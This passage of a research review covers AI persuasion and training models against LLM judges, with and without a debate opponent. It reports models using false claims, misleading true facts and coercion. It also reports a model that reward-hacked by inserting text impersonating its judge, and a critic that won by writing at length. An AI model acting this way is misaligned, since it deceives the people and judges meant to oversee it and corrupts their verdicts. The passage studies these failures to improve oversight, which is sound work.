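| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first five rows, truth has no consistent advantage. Participants who talked to the standard or unrestricted GPT-4o rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. Truth did better among the largest shifts. With the unrestricted model, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

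Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained about as effective at debunking them. The drop was partly due to conversations in which the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory most of the time even without the accuracy instruction. As a result, among people given no particular expectations, belief in the theory fell by 14 points after they talked to a model instructed to promote it.

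Accurate claims are only a partial safeguard, because a persuader can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. "The site failed hours after an update" may be true and still lead the manager to the wrong cause. When promoting a theory, Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but changed beliefs at least as much.

Corrections also helped. After the unrestricted model had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to below its original level. But the correction came last, and participants, unlike the judge in an ordinary debate, had been told by the researchers that the first AI had misled them.

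The instruction and the refusals both changed what the AI would say, but they did not make people better at spotting falsehoods. If a company trains a system only on the manager's verdicts, the training does nothing to preserve these limits on what the system says and may weaken them.

### Training against an LLM judge

Training needs far more verdicts than people can easily supply, so most training experiments use an LLM judge. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also used a simulated listener. A model argued for a conviction using a fixed set of evidence and was rewarded according to the change in the listener's stated probability of guilt. After 100 training steps, the model used false information, misrepresentation and coercion significantly more often.

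Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. RLAIF is the same kind of training with feedback from an AI instead of humans. A Gemini model, Alice, answered mathematics problems, and a weaker LLM judge decided whether Alice's answers were correct. In the debate version, another copy of the model, Bob, wrote a critique before the judge decided, and earned whatever Alice lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them to train either version.

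Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90 percent of solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The LLM judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the LLM judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 percent. Her peak was 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers.

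Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and half of its training went to Bob, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking. It is less likely to explain the higher peak.

The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the LLM judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Instructions alone did not restrain Bob. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for attacking them, and by late in training he rarely conceded.

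They also tried showing the LLM judge two solutions at a time, without a critic. Hacking emerged faster than when the judge saw one solution, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. If both solutions are wrong, a judge that has to pick one can only reward something else, such as style.

Elasky and colleagues examined LLM judges' verdicts without training any model on them. On code and logic problems, adding a critic helped the LLM judge in three of five pairings of models, and cut the share of wrong answers it endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing. The critic helped when it was better than the LLM judge at recognising correct answers and the LLM judge checked what it said. In one of the pairings where the critic didn't help, the LLM judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed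 without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Five pairings are too few to establish that these two conditions determine whether a critic helps, but a company could easily test for both before relying on one.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the quality of the LLM judge or its lead over the trained model matters more. Small models trained on school mathematics problems without a critic, using 12 pairings of model and LLM judge. These are the results for the smallest model with judges from one family:

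| LLM judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better LLM judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but even the best was far from safe. It accepted a neat solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Giving the judge a larger capability lead over the trained model did not reliably delay hacking, and in one planned comparison the pairing with the larger lead reached the hacking threshold 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of a judge's capability from the effect of its lead. Nearly all the LLM judges were at least as capable as the models they judged, so the results provide little evidence about a judge who is much weaker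 than the system.

### One advocate or two

A lone persuader gains from every false claim the listener doesn't notice. In a debate, the same claim also gives the opponent something to attack. Debate can therefore turn selection for false claims into selection against them, even when the judge's bias stays the same.

Return to the flattering argument that beats the true one 55 percent of the time. Suppose that an opponent exposes its flaw in a share *q* of debates, and that the manager then prefers it only 10 percent of the time. Its overall win rate is

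0.55(1 − *q*) + 0.10*q*

which drops below one half once *q* exceeds 1/9. An opponent who exposes the flaw in one debate out of five is enough to make training favour the true argument.

But an opponent can also invent flaws. If an invented flaw in the true argument convinces the manager in another fifth of debates, and the flattering argument wins 90 percent of those, the opponent must expose the real flaw in about 27 percent of debates before the true argument becomes the more likely winner. If nobody can locate the flaw, as with obfuscated arguments, *q* is close to zero and the second advocate adds little.

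This explains why Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while Costello and colleagues found that persuasive AI could push belief either way. Khan's debaters faced an opponent and could support their claims with verified quotations. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, cautions that some early consultancy and debate experiments were designed to give the truth strict advantages. A manager who listens to two engineers argue but can't check any records hears each engineer's objections to the other, but has no verified quotations.

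### From LLM judges to people

The arithmetic of selection applies to any judge with a consistent bias, human or not. Some biases of human and LLM judges also look similar. Bob beat an LLM judge by writing at length, and AI persuaded people more when it could write long messages quickly. Limiting length is therefore worth trying with human judges too, although the word limit in OpenAI's physics debates sometimes stopped the honest debater from explaining an ambiguity.

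The particular tricks and rates probably don't carry over to people. A person would notice a solution that pretended to be the judge. People can also become suspicious after seeing the same trick twenty times, whereas the LLM judges in these training experiments never changed. But people get tired, and few would check a thousand solutions as carefully as the first.

A system trained on a reward model, rather than directly on people's verdicts, first learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and some of what it learns will look absurd to a person. Wen and colleagues point out that this makes fooling people harder. But their programming reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts almost as strongly as reviewers' verdicts did with each other (0.59 and 0.63), so a system that learned to score well on it had also learned a good deal about satisfying reviewers.

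Mathematics is a favourable subject for debate because whether a step is correct does not depend on who reads it. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjects without fixed answers. They also note that their LLM judge resembled the model it judged much more than a person resembles a superhuman AI.

But they add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case the results with LLM judges apply directly, and people have to check the LLM judge instead. Kenton and colleagues could tell when their LLM judge was failing only because they had the correct answers.
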